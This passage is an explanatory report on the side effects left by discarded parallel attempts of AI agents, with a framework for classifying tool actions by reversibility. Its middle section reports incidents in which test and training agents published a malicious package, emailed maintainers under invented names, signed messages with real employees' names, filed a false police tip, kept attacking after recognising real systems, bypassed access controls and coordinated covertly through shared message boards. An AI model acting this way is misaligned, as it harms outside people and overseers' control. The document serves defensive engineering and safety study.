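# Side effects of discarded attempts when parallel AI agents act on real systems

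## Parallel attempts and the assumption that losing ones cost nothing

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop. The program calls the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, feeds the result back and repeats until the task is complete. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes this loop for Codex, the company's coding agent. Each action is a tool call, such as reading a file, running a shell command, sending an email or charging a card.

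Many agents work inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. According to OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, Codex's sandbox controls which files the model can access, which commands it can run and whether it can use the internet.

Models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task often end differently. Operators take advantage of this by running n attempts at a task and keeping the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-n. An attempt is one complete or partial run of an agent at a task; researchers also call it a branch, a rollout or a trajectory. The selector picks the winner and may be a set of tests, another model or a person. A losing attempt is one whose result the selector does not choose and the operator means to discard.

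*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025), an early coding system, made ten attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. For 69.8% of the issues, at least one of the ten edits was correct. Picking an edit at random would have solved 45.8%, while the system's selector solved 57.4%. The selector ran tests that the attempts had written, kept the three edits that passed the most tests, and had a model choose among them. These scores are long out of date, but the way the costs were counted is still typical. The total of about 2,300 dollars was entirely for running models. Nine of every ten edits were discarded, and the total includes nothing for their side effects, because changing a benchmark's copy of some code affects nobody.

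Best-of-n yields n versions of the same thing, and n − 1 of them are surplus from the start. Dividing a task among parallel subagents is different because the main agent can use what each one produces. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) studies coding agents that divide work this way.

### Why discarding text is free

Suppose a user asks a model for eight versions of a letter, keeps one and deletes seven. Nobody has received the deleted letters. The model wrote each version from the same prompt without seeing the others, so none influenced another. The prompt is unchanged, and the user has paid only for some computing time.

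*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) says it is standard practice with language models to sample several independent outputs and take the majority answer, or the best one where a checker exists. Operators now do the same with agents, and two other uses of parallel attempts multiply the number of discarded runs.

With tree search, the agent chooses between attempts earlier and more often. It tries several next steps from one point, scores where each leads, continues from the promising ones and backs up from the poor ones. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries three strategies, each with two variants. When the steps are only text, backing up means deleting a few lines, but an agent that acts on a system has to put everything back as it was before the step. This can take a lot of work for *computer-use*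 agents, which operate a screen and keyboard. For every candidate action, the system in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) restores a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) to the agent's current state and plays the action out there. It uses the results to choose an action, but never copies the trial machines' state into the live one.

Training also depends on parallel runs. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and a training program scores the runs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program keeps the scores and the record of each run but usually has no use for the work itself, so even a high-scoring run is like a losing attempt in that its work goes unused.

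*BunshinRL* (2026), a system for this kind of training, copies an agent's whole workspace so that runs can proceed side by side. It also uses a small classifier to predict the next tool call while the model is still reasoning. The system runs the predicted call in a copied workspace and keeps the result only if the model then makes that call. A wrong prediction therefore causes an action that was not part of any attempt. *SPECMEM* (2026) addresses early calls to tools with irreversible effects, since those effects remain even if the system later rejects the prediction.

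Agents already discard work on this scale in databases. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as human users and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. This is one company's observation and is weak evidence about agents elsewhere. Those agents were also working in a system that supports rollback, which an inbox or a card payment does not.

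### Three conditions for a free discard

For an agent, throwing an attempt away costs only computing time if all of the following hold:

- nothing has changed outside the state that the operator can restore
- the sibling attempts, meaning the other attempts at the same task, have run as they would have run without it
- the attempt has used up nothing scarce.

A snapshot is a saved state of files, memory, a machine or a database, and the restorable state is whatever the operator can return to one. A change outside the restorable state is an external effect, and residue is whatever a losing attempt leaves behind after the operator discards it. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that rolling an agent back to a checkpoint restores its memory but does not undo an email, a booking or an update to a remote service. How much this matters depends on the task. *Speculative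 Actions* (2025) contrasts chess, where a trial move is trivial to take back, with deleting records and placing orders, and would limit guesses to cases where a wrong one can be reversed.

Whether a sandbox prevents external effects depends largely on its network setting, and the defaults differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* states that the agent in a Codex cloud task has no internet access by default, although the user can enable it. The scripts that prepare the environment do have full access, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, so a set-up script that registers something with an outside service can do so once for every environment it prepares. In the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for developers who build their own agents, outbound access is on unless the developer or an inherited template changes it. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes, also leaves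 internet access on by default while keeping the agent away from the host machine. A sandbox with open internet access protects the host machine but not the outside systems an agent calls, such as a hotel's booking service.

Some tool calls also bypass files and shell commands. Codex can use connectors, which link it to outside applications. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can ask for the user's approval when a connector's tool is labeled as having side effects, so this safeguard depends on accurate labels.

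Parallel attempts can disturb each other through anything they share. Wang and Zheng mention simultaneous edits to the same file, and a test runner in one branch that kills the test runner in another. OpenAI advises Codex users not to let two sessions modify the same files. A thorough clean-up afterwards does not fully repair this damage, because the selector has already compared results affected by the interference and may have rejected the better plan.

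Some operators deliberately give up independence between attempts. Park and colleagues let agents share discoveries through a common directory, and on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team of k communicating agents matched the success rate of 4k independent ones. That gain may well justify the choice, but the operator can no longer remove a losing attempt cleanly, because its findings, including any mistaken ones, may already have influenced the winning attempt.

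Besides money, an attempt can use up scarce things that are easier to overlook, such as a daily allowance of calls to an outside service or the last seat at a given fare. A hotel room on hold is unavailable to other guests until the hold ends, even if cancelling is free. People's attention is also scarce. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025), a programmer who runs several coding agents at once, says the natural bottleneck is how fast he can review their output. Computing time is scarce too, but the operator agreed to use it when choosing n.

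### What current products offer

By late 2026 a developer can run best-of-n without building anything. OpenAI brought it to Codex users on the Plus, Pro, Team, Edu and Enterprise plans in June 2025, according to the company announcement quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. OpenAI's *Command line options* lists an "attempts" setting for tasks that Codex runs in the cloud, under a command that OpenAI still labels experimental. Cursor's code editor has a best-of-n command, documented in *Worktrees*, that gives one task to several models at once. Open-source tools such as Emdash (*Best of N*) and Bernstein (*Best-of-N delegation*) do similar work using other companies' agents.

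Cursor, Emdash and Bernstein give each attempt a git worktree, a separate working copy of the files in one code repository. Ubuntu's *How to use workshops with AI agents* calls separate worktrees a best practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor recommend for running different coding agents on shared code.

| Product | Attempts at one task | Selector | Losing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud (OpenAI) | 1 to 4; the default is 1 | The user | Local files change only when the user applies a result |
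| Cursor (Cursor) | One for each model the user names | The user | Remain in their worktrees until the user or the automatic clean-up deletes them |
| Emdash (Emdash) | 2 or 3 advised to start with | The user | The user discards them |
| Bernstein (Bernstein) | At most 5; off by default | Tests, code-style checks, size of the change, running time and a model acting as judge | Bernstein deletes their worktrees |

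Users sometimes combine attempts instead of choosing one. In its announcement of the feature, Cursor describes a parent agent that comments on the results and can, on request, merge parts of several into one change. Parts of a run that the user passed over may therefore end up in the final change.

The makers' promises about losing attempts concern files. Cursor says that the candidates stay isolated from each other and from the user's main copy of the code, and that the command merges nothing by itself. The same page says that an agent can in many cases commit its changes, push them and open a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a shared repository) directly from a worktree. If an agent does this before the user chooses an attempt, its changes have already reached the shared repository, and deleting the worktree will not withdraw the pull request.

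Cursor's sample set-ups copy the project's environment file, which commonly holds passwords and the addresses of services, into each new worktree. Some then run database migrations, which change a database's structure. If the file gives the address of a shared database, following one of these samples correctly makes every attempt run its migration there, even though the worktrees keep the code separate.

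Codex cloud has stronger isolation by default. OpenAI creates a container, a lightweight isolated environment, for a cloud task and keeps the agent off the internet unless the user allows access. In *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*, an independent guide from April 2026, Vaughan reports that each attempt at a task gets its own container. Under the default network setting, a losing attempt should therefore have few ways to leave side effects. This no longer holds once a user opens the network so that the agent can call a live service.

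The documentation shows that parallel attempts are easy to set up, and that the tools' makers mostly have code in mind, where a worktree or a container isolates much of what an attempt affects. Agents that book, buy and write to people do much of their work outside a worktree or container. None of this shows how many teams run parallel attempts, or how many do so with live credentials.

### Example – eight attempts at one trip

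A company runs an agent that plans business travel. To get better itineraries, it uses best-of-n with n set to eight. Eight attempts plan the same trip, and a selector scores the finished plans on price, timing and the traveller's preferences. The company intends to keep one plan and discard the other seven.

The agent has three tools besides search. It can place a hold on a hotel room, email the traveller, and pay an airline 5 dollars for a non-refundable fare lock, which freezes a quoted fare for a limited time. Mohammadi and colleagues use a similar case, in which an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation.

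Each of the eight attempts tries to arrange the whole trip, so each one holds a room, locks a fare and emails the traveller. One trip therefore produces eight holds, eight fees and eight emails. The selector then picks a winner, and the company deletes the other seven sandboxes. Deleting them would be enough if each attempt had only written an itinerary.

Seven rooms are still on hold. The company can probably cancel them if it saved the booking references before deleting the sandboxes that held them. The seven surplus fees, 35 dollars in all, are gone. The traveller has eight emails describing what may be eight different trips, cannot tell which one is real, and may already have replied to the wrong one or rearranged a meeting around it.

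The attempts may also have affected each other. Suppose all eight preferred the same hotel, which had five rooms left. The first five would book those rooms, and the other three would have to plan around a shortage that the first five had caused. One of those three might have had the best flights but lost to a worse plan because it couldn't book the hotel.

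## Cases in which test and training runs reached real people and systems

The business trip is an invented example, but in 2026 AI developers, government bodies and independent researchers reported real cases in which agents wrote to strangers, published software or entered other organisations' systems.

The documented cases come from evaluations and training. None involved a best-of-n product or a best-of-n run, in which one attempt is chosen as the winner. But as with losing attempts, the operators had no use for the work itself, so anything a run left in the outside world was only a side effect.

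The frequency of these cases does not indicate how often ordinary products would cause similar incidents, because many of the agents were taking hacking tests, in some cases with safeguards switched off or with a task that had no solution. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, warns against reading the best-known figures, from the UK AI Security Institute, as a failure rate for commercial AI. An AI travel agent is also more likely to leave residue, because its job is to send emails and hold rooms, and it can do so without exceeding its instructions. The cases are more useful as evidence of what happens after an action has left the sandbox, including who notices it and who has to put things right.

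The lack of product cases offers little reassurance. According to Eurasia Review, three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 that define a "control incident". The term covers significant actions that highly capable agents take without direction from an operator or adversary, and that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight. Eight emails to one traveller would not qualify, because each attempt did what the company had asked. A company that found such a problem would probably apologise to the customer and not report it publicly.

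### Messages to people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the capabilities of new models. In July 2026 it gave agents a hacking challenge in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

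AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block misuse, to measure the models' full capability. The agents did not break out of a sandbox to get online. Each run's virtual machine separated it only from AISI's other systems.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to a summary from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and made five file transfers. A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

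AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the number of runs is a better guide to the number of independent failures than the number of actions. It also found that a faulty prompt in some runs had led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its intended scope. Some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way, so the faulty prompt does not explain every case. It still matters for best-of-n, because an operator who makes n attempts at a broken task gives all n the same reason to look for a solution outside that scope.

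AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and to notify the users the agent had interacted with.

Telling the agent to stop may not have helped much. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic reported in a 23 October review of the case that it was very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even after Anthropic told the model that it was dealing with real developers. An operator therefore needs a way to halt an attempt from outside, by stopping its process or cutting off its tools.

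A later case shows that such behaviour can occur even when safeguards are active. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to find the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the protections built into the model's interface were on. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours Epoch received 487 messages, some of them signed with the names of real employees.

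Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this. The agents had an impossible task and an instruction never to give up, so the case is limited evidence about everyday use. Those two conditions also make the behaviour easier to explain, and an operator can avoid both.

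The case closest to ordinary office work involved no hacking. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, another of its models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model used a form on a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

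On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). The agent never ran them.

### Shared repositories and package registries

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. It found six runs, making up three incidents, in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April.

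Anthropic's prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments. In *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, a hostile article on the opinionated site Blaze Media, Centers (2026) complains that Irregular has not disclosed how widespread the problem was. Anthropic's figures cover only its own models.

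In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained the company's credentials from that system and used them to reach more of the company's systems. It had not targeted this company and had no prior information about it.

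PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, and Anthropic later notified the PyPI team. Removal prevented further downloads but did not undo the code's effects on the 15 systems that had already run it. Neither the agent nor its operator chooses who downloads a package from a registry, so the operator cannot list in advance who will need to clean up.

Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that the environment was simulated, and never reconsidered. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, although it also says that the model went further than it ideally should have. It suggests that the models might have acted differently if they had been told in the prompt that the internet was live. The same risk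 arises if an operator tells agents running parallel attempts that they are only rehearsing but leaves their tools connected to real services.

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten in 122 is about one in twelve, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real systems across a large and varied set of runs, while AISI counted any action outside the intended scope on a single challenge that deliberately allowed internet access. Neither gives a rate that an operator can apply to another system, and the chance that at least one of n attempts leaks (worked out in a later section) depends on that rate.

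### Money

None of these incidents included a completed payment. The closest case was in the same Mythos 5 run, when the model needed an email address to register with PyPI and the email provider required a phone number. The model tried several ways to get money to buy a number and failed, but eventually found a free email provider that did not require one.

That result is weak evidence about agents that can pay. The travel agent in the earlier example has a fare-lock tool and permission to use it, so it would not have met this obstacle. Eurasia Review notes that a company may allow a purchasing agent to compare offers but not to place an order. If one tool does both, the company relies on the agent to observe that limit. A later section covers the separate problem of duplicate payments after a restored checkpoint.

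Finding out what happened can also be expensive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The three investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free model access. The agents' transcripts were too long and numerous for them to read unaided.

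### Outside services

The other two incidents in Anthropic's disclosure involved live services. In four runs of one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued.

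In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and had already entered one company's application when it concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic notes that the more recent model behaved better but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Some agents probed outside services for weaknesses while doing ordinary data retrieval. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the research lab Transluce found agents doing this in May and June 2026, after normal requests failed. Transluce counted seven such probes at the University of New Mexico's digital library and 12 at Data USA, a public statistics service, and found no evidence that any succeeded. The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

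Mint also reports a case that the Australian government has confirmed. On 18 June, an OpenAI model in training gained access to non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal while researching public information on medicines. Officials said the portal held no individual medical information. The task was reasonable to give an agent, and the external effect arose from how the model carried it out.

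Agents can leave behind a very large number of items, even when each one is trivial. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, a New York Times story, describes nearly one million shortened web links that OpenAI's agents created between 9 and 13 July as part of the Hugging Face attack. Engineers at the start-up Parse found them by searching public links. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was reviewing the most serious incidents first and expected the work, including notifying those affected, to take months.

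The affected organisations often learned of an incident only when the operator told them:

| Case | Runs | How those affected found out | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking challenge (AISI) | 10 of 122 | A reviewer caught the malicious code; AISI contacted other affected parties | AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left |
| Three organisations entered by Claude models (Anthropic) | 6 of 141,006 | Anthropic began notifying them on 27 July; the two it reached had noticed nothing | Anthropic is working with those two |
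| Medicare statistics portal (Mint) | One model in training | OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on 10 September, 12 weeks later | The government is investigating |
| Epoch AI's website, first day (TecnoAndroid) | About 40 agents | Epoch noticed the activity itself; Trajectory Labs wrote the next morning | Both agreed to move the tests to a copy of the site |

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, described the same pattern in October. According to Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), models under test had read confidential records at several Indian organisations. None of the organisations had noticed, and the AI companies reported every case. *What Also Happened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a notice in which OpenAI says it has told dozens of third parties about activity by its models and will keep doing so as its review proceeds.

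Anthropic and Trajectory Labs both found their cases by reading saved transcripts. An operator who deletes a discarded attempt's records along with its sandbox may destroy the only evidence of what the attempt did and whom it affected. Logs need to be stored where neither the agent nor the clean-up program can erase them.

TecnoAndroid reports that on 23 October, after the Epoch tests had moved to a copy of the site, some agents recognized that it was a copy and reached the real site despite controls meant to prevent this. Epoch had not consented to the requests it received on 20 October, but it later agreed to further tests in which the agents had internet access, and received more than 65,000 requests during those tests.

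### Runs that changed what other runs did

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, intending to keep them fully isolated from one another. Each agent had its own sandbox, but they all installed software through the same package repository. The repository was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of others running in parallel.

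Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a message board that one of them had set up there. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

The board changed what individual runs did. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on to others. Nine of the 30 runs that the investigators sampled at random had received work that originated with this agent. Some agents also found others with exactly the same task, as attempts in best-of-n would have, and teamed up with them to solve it or to cheat.

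Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments that produced information for the others. If a selector had been choosing among these runs, it might have rejected the one that supplied the winner's key finding. The scores would have looked like n separate results, even though they came partly from joint work. The operators of Park and colleagues' agents had set them up to share discoveries, whereas OpenAI's operators believed their runs were independent.

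These counts are estimates. The investigators depended on data from OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they used AI agents that they call often unreliable for much of the analysis. The main finding is more reliable than the details because it is based largely on a copy of the messages themselves.

Similar things happened with other developers' models. AISI reports that one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. Each run had its own virtual machine, so the earlier agent influenced the later ones through a public website that all of them could reach. TecnoAndroid reports that agents in the Trajectory Labs tests turned a shared store of software packages into a message board. One posted a method for bypassing the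 restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of Epoch's site, and another used it to complete the task.

A shared package store saves time and download costs, and few operators would think of it as a way for attempts to communicate. To keep attempts independent, an operator has to check every service that more than one attempt can write to and every service that shows one attempt's activity to another.

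Traces on a public site can also outlast the run that made them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers who studied the activity took this as a sign that employees had shut the agents down. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the wiki activity as another instance of behaviour it had already documented and did not treat it like the Hugging Face breach. Until the agents stopped, the wiki's moderators had to clean up after them, and the next run could still read any page the moderators missed.

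## Sorting an agent's actions by what they leave behind

An operator who wants losing attempts to cost only computing time has to know what each of the agent's tools can leave behind before the first attempt starts. The work therefore begins with a list of every action the agent can take. Two questions sort most of them:

- Can the operator undo the action, and at what cost?
- Can the action wait until the selector has picked a winner?

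Mohammadi and colleagues take both questions from older research on database transactions and use them to classify actions in Atomix, their system for running agents' tool calls.

### The classes of action

An action is reversible if the operator can undo it completely, as with a file edit or a database write. It is reversible at a cost if undoing it takes money or leaves something behind, as with a hotel reservation that carries a cancellation fee. An action is bufferable if the system can store its effect and apply it later, as with a write to a local file. Emails, money transfers and physical actions are irreversible, so Atomix holds them back until the attempt that issued them is selected.

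File changes fit two of these classes because the operator can both undo and delay them. The hardest actions to handle are those that nobody can undo and whose real result the agent needs before it can continue. The non-refundable fare lock in the earlier travel example is one, if the agent must know that the airline has accepted it before planning the rest of the trip. Labeling such an action doesn't make it safe to run eight times, but the operator can take the tool away from the attempts and use it once, either before they start or after one has won.

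Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study a different problem, in which a user changes their mind while an agent is working. They sort actions only by how far the agent can take them back:

| What happens to the effect | Mohammadi and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| There is none, because the action only reads | No separate class | Idempotent |
| The agent can undo it exactly | Reversible | Reversible |
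| A second action can offset it, at a cost | Reversible at a cost | Compensable |
| The system can delay it without sending anything out | Bufferable | No separate class |
| Nothing can take it back | Irreversible | Irreversible |

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction. That is reasonable when one user has revised one request. With eight attempts, though, the traveller would get eight emails followed by seven corrections, so the other scheme's stricter label suits best-of-n better.

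*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) uses a third definition, under which an effect is reversible only if the system running the agent can restore the earlier state without anyone else's cooperation. By that definition, a hotel hold is irreversible even if cancelling is free, because the hotel has to process the cancellation. This definition is close to the idea of restorable state used earlier, and it is the easiest to check.

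Zhai and colleagues also show what follows in each class when an action turns out to be unwanted. A read needs no undoing, and a reversible action needs one inverse action, which is usually easy. A compensable action always involves some loss, and after an irreversible one the user can no longer get everything they asked for. These results follow directly from the definitions. In practice, a better tool can reduce the consequences of an unwanted action, for example by saving a draft where the old tool sent a message, but a better model or planner cannot reduce them once the action has happened. In best-of-n, the operator has to clean up after n − 1 attempts every time, even when nothing has gone wrong.

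They summarise a task by the share of its tools that only read or are exactly reversible. The travel agent has four tools (search, hold, email and fare lock), and only search qualifies, so its share is 0.25. From this they infer that at least three quarters of the steps in a run will have effects that can't be exactly reversed. That would be true if the agent used its tools equally often, but an agent that searches 37 times and uses each of the other tools once has only three such steps in 40. The share is useful for comparing sets of tools but does not predict how much clean-up a run will need.

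### Which actions may run early

Sorting tells the operator what an action leaves behind. A further rule is needed to decide whether an attempt may perform the action before anyone knows that the attempt will win. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives one for a related case, in which a system saves time by starting a step with a guess at its input before the previous step has finished. The step is admissible, meaning that it may start early, only if at least one of these holds:

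- it has no side effect, because it only generates text or reads
- it is idempotent, so that the early call and the corrected call end in one and the same result
- the system stages it behind a commit, for example as a draft or a queued message, and drops it if the guess was wrong.

Idempotent actions need care in best-of-n. Fareed's example is a write to a record with a fixed identifier, where the corrected write replaces the mistaken one. If eight attempts write eight itineraries to the same trip record, the record ends up with the itinerary of whichever attempt wrote last. The operator has to write the winner's version again after the selection, and until then other attempts and programs may read a losing version. If the attempts book eight different hotels, they share no record, so all eight bookings remain.

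Fareed rules out running a step early if it fails the test, however high its expected value, because his formula for that value leaves out side effects. The formula is P × L − (1 − P) × C, where P is the chance that the guess is good enough, L is the value of the time saved and C is the cost of the model's tokens. If starting early saves ten seconds of an analyst's time at 100 dollars an hour, L is about 28 cents. With P at 0.9 and C at 2 cents, the expected value is about 25 cents, well above the formula's threshold for going ahead, which is never higher than C. But if the step sends an email, one recipient in ten gets a wrong message, and no term in the formula accounts for that.

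Adding the missing harm term to the formula works when the harm has a price that the operator pays. If a wrong guess also wastes a 5-dollar fare lock, the expected value in the same example falls to about minus 25 cents, and the formula gives the right answer, which is to wait. Adding the term does not work for a false tip to the police or a malicious package on a stranger's computer, because the operator cannot estimate such harm in advance and other people bear it.

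Best-of-n strengthens the case for a strict rule. Fareed's method is for guesses that are usually right, but best-of-n discards most attempts by design. When eight attempts run and one is kept, any given attempt's action has, on average, a one-in-eight chance of being wanted.

Fareed's admissibility test is stricter than Atomix about compensable steps. His heading for the test mentions them, but none of its three conditions covers them, so a hotel hold that the operator can cancel would fail. Atomix would place the hold at once and cancel it if the attempt lost. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the hotel, and anyone else outside the system, can see the hold in the meantime. Fareed's test is safer for parallel attempts, since eight holds can use up the rooms that the attempts are competing for. However, he supports the test only by argument, because his numerical checks, which use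 synthetic data, cover only the cost formula.

### Reads that have costs

A discarded read usually leaves nothing to reverse. Fareed treats it as using only tokens, and Zhai and colleagues set the cost of undoing it at zero. But a read can also use up a scarce resource or disclose information, and n attempts multiply both effects.

Attempts that use the same account often share one limit on calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification for a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls. If the limit applies to the account, eight attempts can exhaust it together. If the server then refuses calls from a later attempt, that attempt may lose because of its timing, even if its plan was better.

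Some links work only once, such as a link that signs a user in or downloads a purchased file. The first attempt to open such a link uses it up, and the other attempts get an error. Other links perform an action when opened, such as confirming an email address or cancelling a subscription. Opening one of these is a write, even though the agent only called a tool for reading web pages.

Reading also puts load on the site. Eight attempts that each open 200 pages make 1,600 requests, and the site's owner may reasonably take this for scraping and block the account or the IP address. The block then also affects the winning attempt and everyone else at the company who uses the same connection.

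A query can reveal what the operator intends to do. If an agent repeatedly looks up one small company's accounts, directors and premises, the data provider may guess that someone wants to buy it. Deleting the losing attempts does not delete the provider's logs. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, partly to avoid sending out data by accident. Few people could check the inputs of every search in eight attempts, so a list of terms that must never appear in a query is more practical.

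A cache reduces most of these effects. The operator sends each query once, stores the answer and gives it to every attempt that makes the same query. The selector then compares plans based on the same prices, although those prices may be out of date by the time the chosen attempt books. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes new fields that specify how long a client may reuse a result and whether a shared cache may keep it. These fields apply to documents that a server offers for reading and to lists of what it offers, but not to the results of tool calls, so the operator has to decide which of those results are safe to reuse.

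### Eleven common actions

Mohammadi and colleagues classify file edits, database writes, reservations, purchases, transfers and emails. The table classifies these and other common actions of coding and office agents by the same two questions. Where an action's class depends on circumstances, the table gives the safer label for parallel attempts.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Can it wait? | Label |
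|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the attempt's own copy | Yes, by deleting the copy | Yes | Bufferable |
| Push code to a shared repository (git push) | Partly; others may have copied the code, and the push may have started other programs | Yes; the agent can save the change locally | Irreversible |
| Open a pull request | Partly; closing it does not recall the notifications | Yes | Irreversible |
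| Start a continuous-integration run (automatic building and testing of new code) | The operator can cancel it but has spent the machine time | Often not, because the agent needs the test results | Reversible at a cost if it only tests; irreversible if it also releases software |
| Write to a production database | Only until other people or programs have used the new value | Usually | Irreversible, unless the write stays in an open transaction |
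| Place a hotel hold | Yes, perhaps for a fee; other guests cannot have the room meanwhile | Yes, but the room may go | Reversible at a cost |
| Charge a card | Sometimes, with a refund | Yes | Irreversible, unless the seller guarantees a refund |
| Send an email | No | Yes | Irreversible |
| Upload a package to a public registry | No, once anyone has installed it | Yes | Irreversible |
| Look up a price | Nothing to undo, but the call counts towards any limit | No; the agent needs the answer | Read with a shared cost |
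| Open a one-time link | No | Rarely | Irreversible; open it once, outside the attempts |

Holding back irreversible actions is practical because most of them can wait. Continuous integration is harder to delay, because coding agents depend on test results to improve their work. Running the same tests inside each attempt's own copy avoids the problem, as long as the tests do not call live services.

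The database row is stricter than the classification by Mohammadi and colleagues, who label database writes as reversible. The stored value can be restored, but in a production system another program may already have acted on it, for example by shipping an order, and restoring the value does not undo the shipment.

A label also depends on the route an action takes. In Metere's scheme, a file write counts as reversible if it goes through a buffer that the system controls, and as irreversible if it takes any other route. The system can therefore label a command by its route, without having to predict what the command will do to the disk.

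Tools that can do many different things are hard to label. A tool that runs any database command can read one row or delete a table, and a shell can do almost anything. The operator can label such a tool by the worst thing it can do, or split it into narrower tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a split that GitHub uses for its own agent workflows. The agent's connection to GitHub is read-only, a separate job with its own permissions performs the writes, and a gateway controls which tools the agent can see. An operator running parallel attempts could give every attempt the read-only connection and run the writing job only for the selected attempt.

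### Who assigns the label

The author of a tool knows best what its code does. The Model Context Protocol lets authors describe this in four optional annotations:

- read-only: the tool does not modify its environment (assumed false if absent)
- destructive: the tool may delete or overwrite things and not only add them (assumed true)
- idempotent: repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect (assumed false)
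- open-world: the tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does (assumed true).

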